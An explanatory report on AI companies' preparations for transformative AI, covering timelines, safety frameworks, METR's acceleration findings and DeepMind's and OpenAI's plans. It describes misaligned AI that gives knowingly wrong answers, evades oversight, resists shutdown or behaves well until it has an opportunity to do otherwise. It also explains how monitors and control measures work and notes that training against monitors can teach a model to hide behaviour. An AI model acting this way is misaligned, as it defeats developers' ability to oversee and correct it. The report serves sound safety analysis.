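# How AI companies prepare for transformative AI, and whether it lowers the risk

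## What would it mean for a company to prepare for transformative AI?

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A few companies say they may build it soon. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China also develop highly capable models. Since 2023, many of these companies have published plans, safety policies and risk reports describing how they are preparing.

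In this report, preparing means reducing the chance of serious harm by acting before a danger arrives. A published document is weak evidence that a company has done this.

### Three terms and a date that moves

The term "transformative AI" comes from grant-making. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more detailed definition, AI qualifies if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It also qualifies if it could do, at roughly human cost, the jobs that made up most full-time employment or more than half of all wages in 2016. Surveillance or autonomous weapons would count too, if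 they became powerful enough to drive such a transition themselves. The definition is based on AI's effect on the world, so a system could be transformative while lacking many human abilities.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is instead defined by how AI compares with people. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google (2025) defines it more loosely as AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and doesn't require the AI to be autonomous or the tasks to be economically valuable. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field.

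Small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. The combined answers gave even odds that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date for even odds was 2116.

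The forecast dates for machines doing every task and every occupation are 69 years apart. That is odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should nearly coincide. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys, and they do not know the cause. Respondents reached the occupations question only after thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made automation seem harder. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions were to consider only feasibility. The dates are three years old and of little use now, but the gap is a good reason to ask what each forecaster means by AGI before comparing their dates.

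A similar mismatch appeared in 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That spring, the median expert on a forecasting panel had put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The panel's definition, given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), required a commercially available system to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Brockman and the panel were answering different questions, though they may well also disagree about what AI systems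 can do.

Forecasts about transformative AI can refer to different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably changes society. AI researchers mostly forecast the capability, while economists mostly forecast the social change, so predictions of AGI by 2030 and of no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

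Safety work has to be based on what an AI system can do, because a dangerous capability can cause harm before anyone sells it widely and can appear in a system that nobody would call AGI. A company can therefore prepare sensibly without settling what AGI means, as long as it knows which capabilities it is worried about.

### The harms at issue

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach. It sorts the possible harms by who or what is at fault, because the remedies differ.

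Misuse occurs when a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm that its developer did not intend, such as by helping a hacker attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when the AI system itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, even though the system "knows" they are wrong. They use "know" broadly enough to include even a bias learned in training. The outcome people fear most from misalignment is loss of control, in which developers can no longer correct or shut down a system.

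In an accident, which Shah and colleagues call a mistake, neither the user nor the system is hostile. An AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. Structural harm comes from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. A race between companies is an obvious example. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it feared late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

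The charter also warns against uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", a harm that fits the scheme badly. If a company's leaders used their own system to take power, the developer would intend the harm, so by these definitions it would be neither misuse nor misalignment. It would hardly be structural either, since different behaviour by those leaders would have prevented it. Shah and colleagues say their four areas are not exhaustive, but the omission still matters because a company writing its own safety plan has little reason to treat itself as the threat.

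Their paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It leaves out accidents on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering should make severe ones unlikely. It also leaves out structural harm, because a single developer can do little about it without new norms or institutions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, also covers effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

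### What the companies have published

The current run of documents began in February 2023 with OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement of aims, one of which was that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should rise. That September, Anthropic (2023) issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of what are now called safety frameworks. These policies describe the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

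Google DeepMind added its paper on AGI safety in April 2025. By that November at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, more than half of them during that year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Many of the frameworks' measures were voluntary. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and committed to publishing roadmaps with detailed safety goals, along with risk reports covering all its deployed models. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the whole field had to slow down enough to steer safely.

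The activity behind these documents falls into five kinds.

A company can forecast what its future models will be able to do and test what its current ones can do already. Shah and colleagues describe an approach in which developers pick a level of ability at which severe misuse becomes possible, tie it to a score on a set of tasks, and forecast when a model will reach that score so that the safeguards are ready in time.

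Safety research aims to develop methods that do not exist yet and improve those that do not work well enough. The central example is finding a way to supervise a system more capable than its supervisor.

Safeguards and security apply existing methods. In October 2024, Anthropic described a layered design: controls on who gets access, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and rapid fixes when someone gets around the filters. To guard against theft, it planned to require more than one person to authorise access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

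A company also needs rules about who may stop a project, on what evidence, and who can overrule them. These rules get less attention than the technical work, but without them a bad test result may not change what the company does. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. Anthropic has a more modest rule. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints members of the company's board, may request outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers. This power does not allow the trust to halt a release.

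The last kind is work with governments and the public, which includes publishing risk reports, admitting outside evaluators and lobbying for laws. Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and audits, place evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast companies may use AI to build better AI. Of the five kinds, this one is the most direct way to bind competitors, who can ignore another company's internal rules.

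### Why the effect is hard to measure

Engineers can count road deaths before and after a new safety rule, but nobody can do the same for a catastrophe that has not happened. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026 (2026)*, a review of the evidence on different AI risks, reports many recorded incidents of fraud and cyberattacks, with numbers rising fast. It finds that the evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert judgement.

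Shah and colleagues call the resulting position an "evidence dilemma", in which developers must prepare for severe harm before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause it. They are right that waiting would be worse, but the same lack of evidence makes it hard to tell good preparation from bad. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update found that frameworks often fail to connect a capability to its likely real-world effect, which leaves the level of risk a company accepts implicit in the response it chooses.

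Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that preparation works. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year without preparation and that good preparation halves it to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% if the preparation did nothing and about 95% if it worked. An observer who began with even odds on the two possibilities would end the decade about 51% confident that the preparation worked, because a decade without a catastrophe was likely either way.

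The other difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had not prepared, or had not existed. Amodei writes that Anthropic's founding idea was that a careful company could reduce the overall risk from AI below what it would be without that company. This is the right comparison to make, but one side of it is a guess. Without Anthropic, its researchers would presumably have worked elsewhere, and its rivals might have felt less pressure to hurry, or less pressure to be careful.

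Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker learns little from a forecast of a 20% chance of some event about whether a given action would change that chance. To work that out, a forecaster has to estimate the risk with and without the action and defend the difference.

### From a forecast to a lower risk

People can examine the steps by which preparation would have to work. A company forecasts or detects a dangerous capability, makes a plan, and gives the plan staff, computing power and authority. The plan's rules and resources then lead the company to a decision it would not otherwise have made, and that decision lowers the chance of harm. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a plan may get no staff, a well-staffed team's findings may not change any launch date, or a company may delay a launch without using the time to remove any danger.

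It is usually easier to show that preparation changed a company's decision than that the decision reduced risk. The release of GPT-6 Astra is an example. OpenAI determined that the model's hacking ability could reach the "critical" threshold in its safety framework. According to Axios, the company then slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. The test changed a decision, which is more than many plans achieve, but it is far less clear whether that decision lowered the chance of serious harm, and by how much. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight.

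Even a real reduction in one company's risk may lower the total risk only slightly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that over ten years one company's systems have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and those of all its rivals together have a 9% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.99 × 0.91), or about 9.9%. If the company halves its own risk to 0.5%, the total falls to 1 − (0.995 × 0.91), or about 9.5%, a drop of less than a twentieth of its previous level.

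The company's influence on rivals could easily matter more than its own improvement. If they copied its methods and cut their combined risk by a tenth, from 9% to 8.1%, the total would fall to about 8.6%. If its presence instead made them hurry and raised their risk from 9% to 9.5%, the whole benefit of its own improvement would be lost. Amodei relies on the favourable effect, which he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits and customers reward it, and competitors follow. He also concedes that the effect is stronger for a company in the lead, and that being ahead accelerates the field. Even a thorough risk report on the company's own models cannot show which effect is larger.

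## When do the companies expect it, and do independent forecasters agree?

Whether a company's preparations come in time depends on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Leaders of the largest AI companies mostly expect AI that matches people at intellectual work before 2030, and one of them thinks it is already here. Independent forecasters disagree with each other. One well-known group expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, decades before the Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AGI.

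### The companies' dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the next few years, noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The table gives more specific statements. Anthropic's comes from its advice to the White House on AI policy, Sam Altman's from an OpenAI livestream, and Meta's from a public letter by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, spoke to the *Financial Times*, and Elon Musk, xAI's founder, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

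| Company | Who and when | Milestone | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman, October 2025 | A "true automated AI researcher" | March 2028, as an internal goal |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman, September 2026 | AGI, with no fixed definition | Already reached, in his personal view |
| Anthropic | Policy submission, March 2025 | AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
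| Google DeepMind | Shah and colleagues, April 2025 | AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks | "Plausible" by 2030 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, July 2025 | Superintelligence | No date, but "in sight" |
| Microsoft | Suleyman, February 2026 | AI that can do most professional work at a computer | Within 12 to 18 months |
| xAI | Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |

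Some of these statements commit the speaker to much more than others. Google DeepMind uses 2030 as a planning assumption. It wants to be ready if AGI comes that early, but doesn't necessarily think that's likely. Altman's date is a goal, and companies sometimes miss their goals. Musk made a flat prediction, and his record is poor. In March 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any single human in 2025, and he has since pushed his date back about as fast as time has passed.

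OpenAI was not officially calling GPT-6 Astra AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), though many readers took the launch as a declaration that the company had built AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that OpenAI said the model likely marked AGI's onset. Brockman's own answers fit Android Authority's account better. When a reporter asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, relayed the exchange and concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

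OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system adapts to unfamiliar puzzles. Academics who spoke to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, objected that ARC-AGI-3 covers only one part of general intelligence, and that nobody has a definition stable enough to judge the claim by. Neither test measures economically valuable work, which is the basis of the definition in OpenAI's own charter. For now, Brockman's belief is an opinion, and although he is well informed, he has an interest in the answer.

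### A panel that expects 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting events). Its median of 2050 comes from a survey it ran between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

That median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Panellists first gave the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert put it at 80%. Supposing that this does happen, the median expert then gave a 25% chance by 2039, even odds by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and moves the date for even odds into the late 2050s. These figures are rough, because medians of separate answers do not combine exactly. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with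 even odds by 2047 if it does happen.

Asking people to predict what a panel will think adds another source of error. The Forecasting Research Institute had already revised its first report on the panel after a critic who writes as titotal explained an error involving such a question.

The same survey also asked a question closer to transformative AI, using a scale of technological importance on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave about 32%. Both figures are well above the roughly 20% chance given for AGI by 2039. So the panel's late date for AGI doesn't mean its members expect AI to change little over the next few decades.

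They have also tended to expect slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that both groups had underestimated AI's progress on three well-known benchmarks. It happened again during the spring survey. One question was about the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that a model completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

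A panel can underestimate how fast AI will improve on a software benchmark and still be right that AI will take decades to beat strong professionals in every office job. But these forecasts are seven months old and predate the most important evidence of the year.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

That evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October studying whether AI was speeding up the work of building better AI. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

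METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that puts many benchmark results on a single scale. Since October 2025, that index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

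The number is less certain than the interval suggests. Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and the factor fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

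METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found that models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

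Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence left out. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

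The public benchmark scores support the claim that progress has sped up, but the claim that AI is the main cause depends on reasons redacted from the public version, as Cotra (2026) observed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version.

Cotra's main argument is that doubling the pace of AI progress is more dramatic than it sounds. A model's capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for the overall pace to double. If the two used to contribute equally, for instance, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and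 only labour speeds up, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so her final guess is that labour has to become about ten times as productive.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, but this apparently close agreement should not count for much. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey in it gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of problems with the sample and the framing. METR's previous research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The benchmark index is better evidence than people's own sense of how productive they have become.

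Another doubt is whether AI will improve as quickly at tasks that require judgement, such as choosing a research direction. Well-specified tasks are easier to train on because a computer can check the answers. Later in November, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If judgement improves slowly, AI could keep speeding up research for years without replacing the researchers.

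### Forecasts after the METR report

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project, the group that produced *AI 2027*, brought its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately and substantially slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the group's shortest timeline, gave only a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029.

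They estimated from METR's figures that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. They then tried several ways of extending the trend:

- One projects the growth of "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try, and reaches the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027.
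- Another extends Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI has automated, and gives late 2027.
- A third extends the productivity gains that staff report, and gives mid-2028.
- Their full model, when they keep only the runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. If they also require a slower pace in May 2026, the date moves later.

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely on much the same data from inside Anthropic. If the true acceleration is closer to a factor of 1.4 than 2, AI's contribution would bring the pace to only about 1.3 times the historical rate, and most of these dates would shift later together.

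The group's record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group deserves credit for publishing its errors and revising its forecasts in public. Still, a company shouldn't base its plans solely on a forecast that can move by a year in three months.

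Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. The findings are evidence against the view that limited computing power prevents extra research labour from producing large gains, but a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

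Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, estimated about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Both estimates come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026.

### Do insiders know more, or gain more?

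Company leaders might give early dates because they can see things outsiders cannot, or because early dates help them raise money, sell shares and attract staff.

METR's visit to Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of the first explanation. If insiders' private data did not support their public warnings, outsiders who saw the data should have been unimpressed. Instead, METR found an acceleration, which its own team had not expected, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz also noted that the scores of released models alone could be read as a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend. That reading is hard to sustain once the unreleased models are included, and he pointed out that people with access to such information had been giving warnings like this all along.

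Anthropic's statements from the summer also suggest that the company isn't simply hyping its progress, because its public claim was more modest than its private assessment. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version of the same document had a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in it.

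Anthropic did, however, have a reason to round down, because its safety policy calls for a response once the pace of progress reaches a threshold, a doubling plausibly caused by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. Companies can gain from sounding close to a breakthrough when they talk to investors, but their own safety rules can give them a reason to sound further away, so incentives do not always favour early dates.

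The case for the second explanation is mostly circumstantial. Anthropic sold shares to the public this autumn and stated in its filing for the sale that it "may imminently meet" the same threshold. This statement is ambiguous evidence, because the law penalises companies that mislead investors but also encourages them to list every risk they can think of. Brockman announced the "AGI era" at a product launch, where a sales motive is easier to see.

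People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, which could explain why staff expect it sooner without any secret knowledge or salesmanship. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) fits this explanation quite well. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults, although the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. If secret knowledge about current models explained the gap, the two groups should have disagreed about the present too, though staff might still have private information about the trend.

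Several kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations. The simplest test is to ask insiders and outsiders the same questions anonymously and score their answers when the dates arrive. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) makes a start by comparing the forecasts of AI company employees with those of economists, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. Salesmanship would be the more likely explanation if leaders gave earlier dates in public than their employees gave anonymously, or if leaders' dates moved earlier before each funding round. Short timelines among former employees who have sold their shares could not come from a financial stake, though selection could still explain them. The evidence that insiders are better informed would no longer rest on one company if outside evaluators who saw the internal data at OpenAI,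 Google DeepMind and Meta also changed their minds.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sensibly concludes that company leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress but too optimistic, perhaps by a few years. The METR report strengthens the first half of that judgement by showing that insiders were right about the pace of their own research over the past year. Predicting the date of AGI also requires knowing how AI will cope with work that nobody can score automatically, so the report doesn't show that insiders are right about that date.

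### A safeguard begun in January 2027

A company can act without deciding which forecast is right, but it needs to know how long its safeguards will take. A safeguard started in January 2027 would be ready in January 2028 if the work takes one year, or in January 2029 if it takes two. The table shows the chance that the safeguard comes too late under each forecast, assuming the company needs it when the forecaster's milestone is reached.

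| Forecast | Milestone | Too late if work takes one year | Too late if work takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% | At least 35–65% |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 10% | About 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI on sale at a limited cost | About 2% | About 4% |
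| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI on sale at a limited cost | About 1.5% | About 3% |

Only the first row's 35–65% and Erdil's 20% come directly from the forecasters. The other figures are calculated by assuming that the chance is the same in every year. For the expert panel, this means spreading the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 over the thirteen years from 2027. The real chance is probably lower in the early years, so the panel's figures are more likely too high than too low. The Anthropic survey has no row because its 91% is a share of people, which can't be converted into a probability without knowing how confident each person was.

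The rows cover different milestones, so they are not competing answers to the same question. The panel counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale at a limited cost, and a company could be using a system that can evade the company's control long before then. The panel's figures are therefore too low for planning a safeguard meant to control such a system.

Other safeguards are late whichever AGI forecast is right. GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking in September 2026, so if OpenAI starts work in January on a defence against hacking at that level, the defence will arrive after the ability.

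A company that is unsure which forecast is right has reason to start early. Suppose it gives the AI Futures Project a one-in-five chance of being right and otherwise trusts the expert panel. Using 50% as the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, the chance that the company's one-year project finishes too late is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1.5%, or about 11%. Most of that comes from the forecast the company thinks is probably wrong. If the harm would be catastrophic, 11% is high enough to justify starting at once, and perhaps also building a cruder safeguard that takes three months.

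### Whether the companies plan by their own dates

Some of the companies' plans do reflect these dates. Google DeepMind assumes that powerful AI might arrive by 2030, so Shah and colleagues concentrate on safety methods that the company could quickly add to the way it trains models now. This is a reasonable response to a short deadline, but it leaves less room for slower work that might be needed if those methods fail.

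Anthropic's rule depends on the pace of research rather than a calendar date. According to Cotra, the company crosses the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling of that pace. A forecast alone can therefore create an obligation for the company, unlike most predictions by chief executives.

Spending is a poor guide to when companies expect transformative AI. According to Axios, OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors, but a company that expected only steady growth in demand for AI might buy as many. A company's behavior is stronger evidence when it accepts a cost that makes sense only if its predicted date is right, such as turning down revenue to finish a safeguard sooner.

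OpenAI's goals have the clearest dates. Altman set a target of September 2026 for an AI system that could work as a research intern, and March 2028 for an automated researcher. Any safeguard meant to keep the automated researcher under control would need to be ready by the later date. If it takes two years to build, OpenAI needed to start on it by March 2026.

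## What do the companies plan to do about AI that matches or exceeds people?

If a company builds an automated AI researcher, its staff will be responsible for work they cannot fully check. Google DeepMind has published the most detailed plan for supervising such a system. OpenAI plans to release models gradually and to have AI do much of the safety research. Since November 2026, it has also planned to agree on limits with its rivals. Anthropic has a public list of dated goals and relies heavily on catching misalignment before it does damage. Most other companies have published far less, and the head of the French company Mistral has said he doesn't believe in AGI.

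### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

Shah and colleagues assume that developers will build AGI with roughly today's methods, and they see nothing in those methods that would stop progress at human level. They also think AI might automate enough research to start a runaway loop in which better AI produces still better AI at an increasing pace.

Much of the plan also depends on the assumption that AI's abilities won't make large, sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Even if a company gained in a month what used to take a year, it would pass through the levels in between and could test its safety methods at each one. It could therefore prepare for the next few increases in scale and leave far more capable systems for later. But this works only if the company stays at each level long enough to run the tests, and Shah and colleagues concede that a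 runaway loop would leave very little time to notice problems and react.

The companies concentrate on misuse and misalignment because both involve an adversary, either a hostile user or the AI system itself, that looks for weaknesses ordinary testing missed.

To prevent misuse, Google DeepMind tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. If it could, the company limits who can use the dangerous abilities, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use and protects its weights from theft. A separate team then tries to break these safeguards. Shah and colleagues would give that team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the team does.

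The first defence against misalignment is to train the model to have the right aims. Someone has to judge the model's answers during training, which becomes difficult once the model is more capable than the judge. Shah and colleagues compare this to a person trying to rate a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go.

Their proposed solution is *amplified oversight*, which aims to give the model the feedback that a person would give after understanding all its reasons and reflecting for as long as necessary. In one version, two copies of the model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. If one copy slips in a subtle error, the other gains by exposing it, so the judge only has to follow an explanation of the error rather than find it alone. The company trains the model on these judgements and adds situations in which it is likely to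 fail, since a model that behaves well in training may behave badly in unfamiliar situations. The method depends on the hypothesis that questions too hard for people to judge can be broken down into questions they can judge.

The second line of defence is there in case training fails. The company treats the model like an employee who may be a spy. It limits what the model can reach, logs what it does and watches for unusual behaviour. A cheap monitor checks everything and sends suspicious cases to a more capable and expensive one. Shah and colleagues warn that training a model to satisfy its monitor could teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. A company that follows this advice has to avoid training the model on what the monitor catches, even though that would be an easy fix.

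Google DeepMind also wants to be able to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The easiest argument is that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues expected in April 2025 that this might soon stop working, and GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability suggests they were right. Once that argument is no longer plausible, the company has to show that its monitors would catch a harmful act in time, or that training gave the model the right aims. It would be best to understand the model's inner workings well enough to certify it, but Shah and colleagues say researchers are far from able to do so.

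They want methods they can add quickly, so they pass over some that might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. They recommend that somebody also invest in slower work, such as formal methods, which prove mathematically how a system will behave.

Shah and colleagues call the plan a research agenda with many unsolved problems, and they consider governance at least as important as the technical work they describe. They note that if only one developer blocks a dangerous use, an attacker can switch to a less secure rival.

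The plan covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults and some aspects of AI improving itself. Its largest gap is the new risks of superintelligence, which it leaves to future work. If AI began improving itself in a runaway loop, which Shah and colleagues consider plausible, that work might have to be finished within months.

### OpenAI's gradual releases

OpenAI's oldest safety method is to release increasingly strong models and learn from how people use them. In its 2023 statement of aims, the company argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to adapt. Its leaders still think this way. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) warned that good outcomes were not guaranteed, and TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* took its title from his description of how the company would proceed. Altman also contrasted a future in which a few companies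 control superintelligence with one in which people hold power more widely, which is another reason to release models rather than keep them inside one company.

Gradual release works well for faults that show up in ordinary use and that a company can repair. Shah and colleagues recommend a similar approach for most risks, which they call "observe and mitigate", but reject it for severe harms because the first failure could be catastrophic. Gradual release also does little about a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do otherwise, or one that does its damage inside the company before release.

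In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz disputes the premise that progress will be smooth enough to learn from. He thinks AI has already changed abruptly several times, and that many current trends in its behavior could reverse as it becomes more capable. If so, experience with today's models could be misleading about future ones. He also objects to the idea that AI can remain a "mere tool" that people direct indefinitely.

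OpenAI's other long-standing plan is to have AI do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In July 2023 the company gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run many copies of it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 but kept the idea. The four years end in July 2027, eight months before Altman's target date for a true automated AI researcher.

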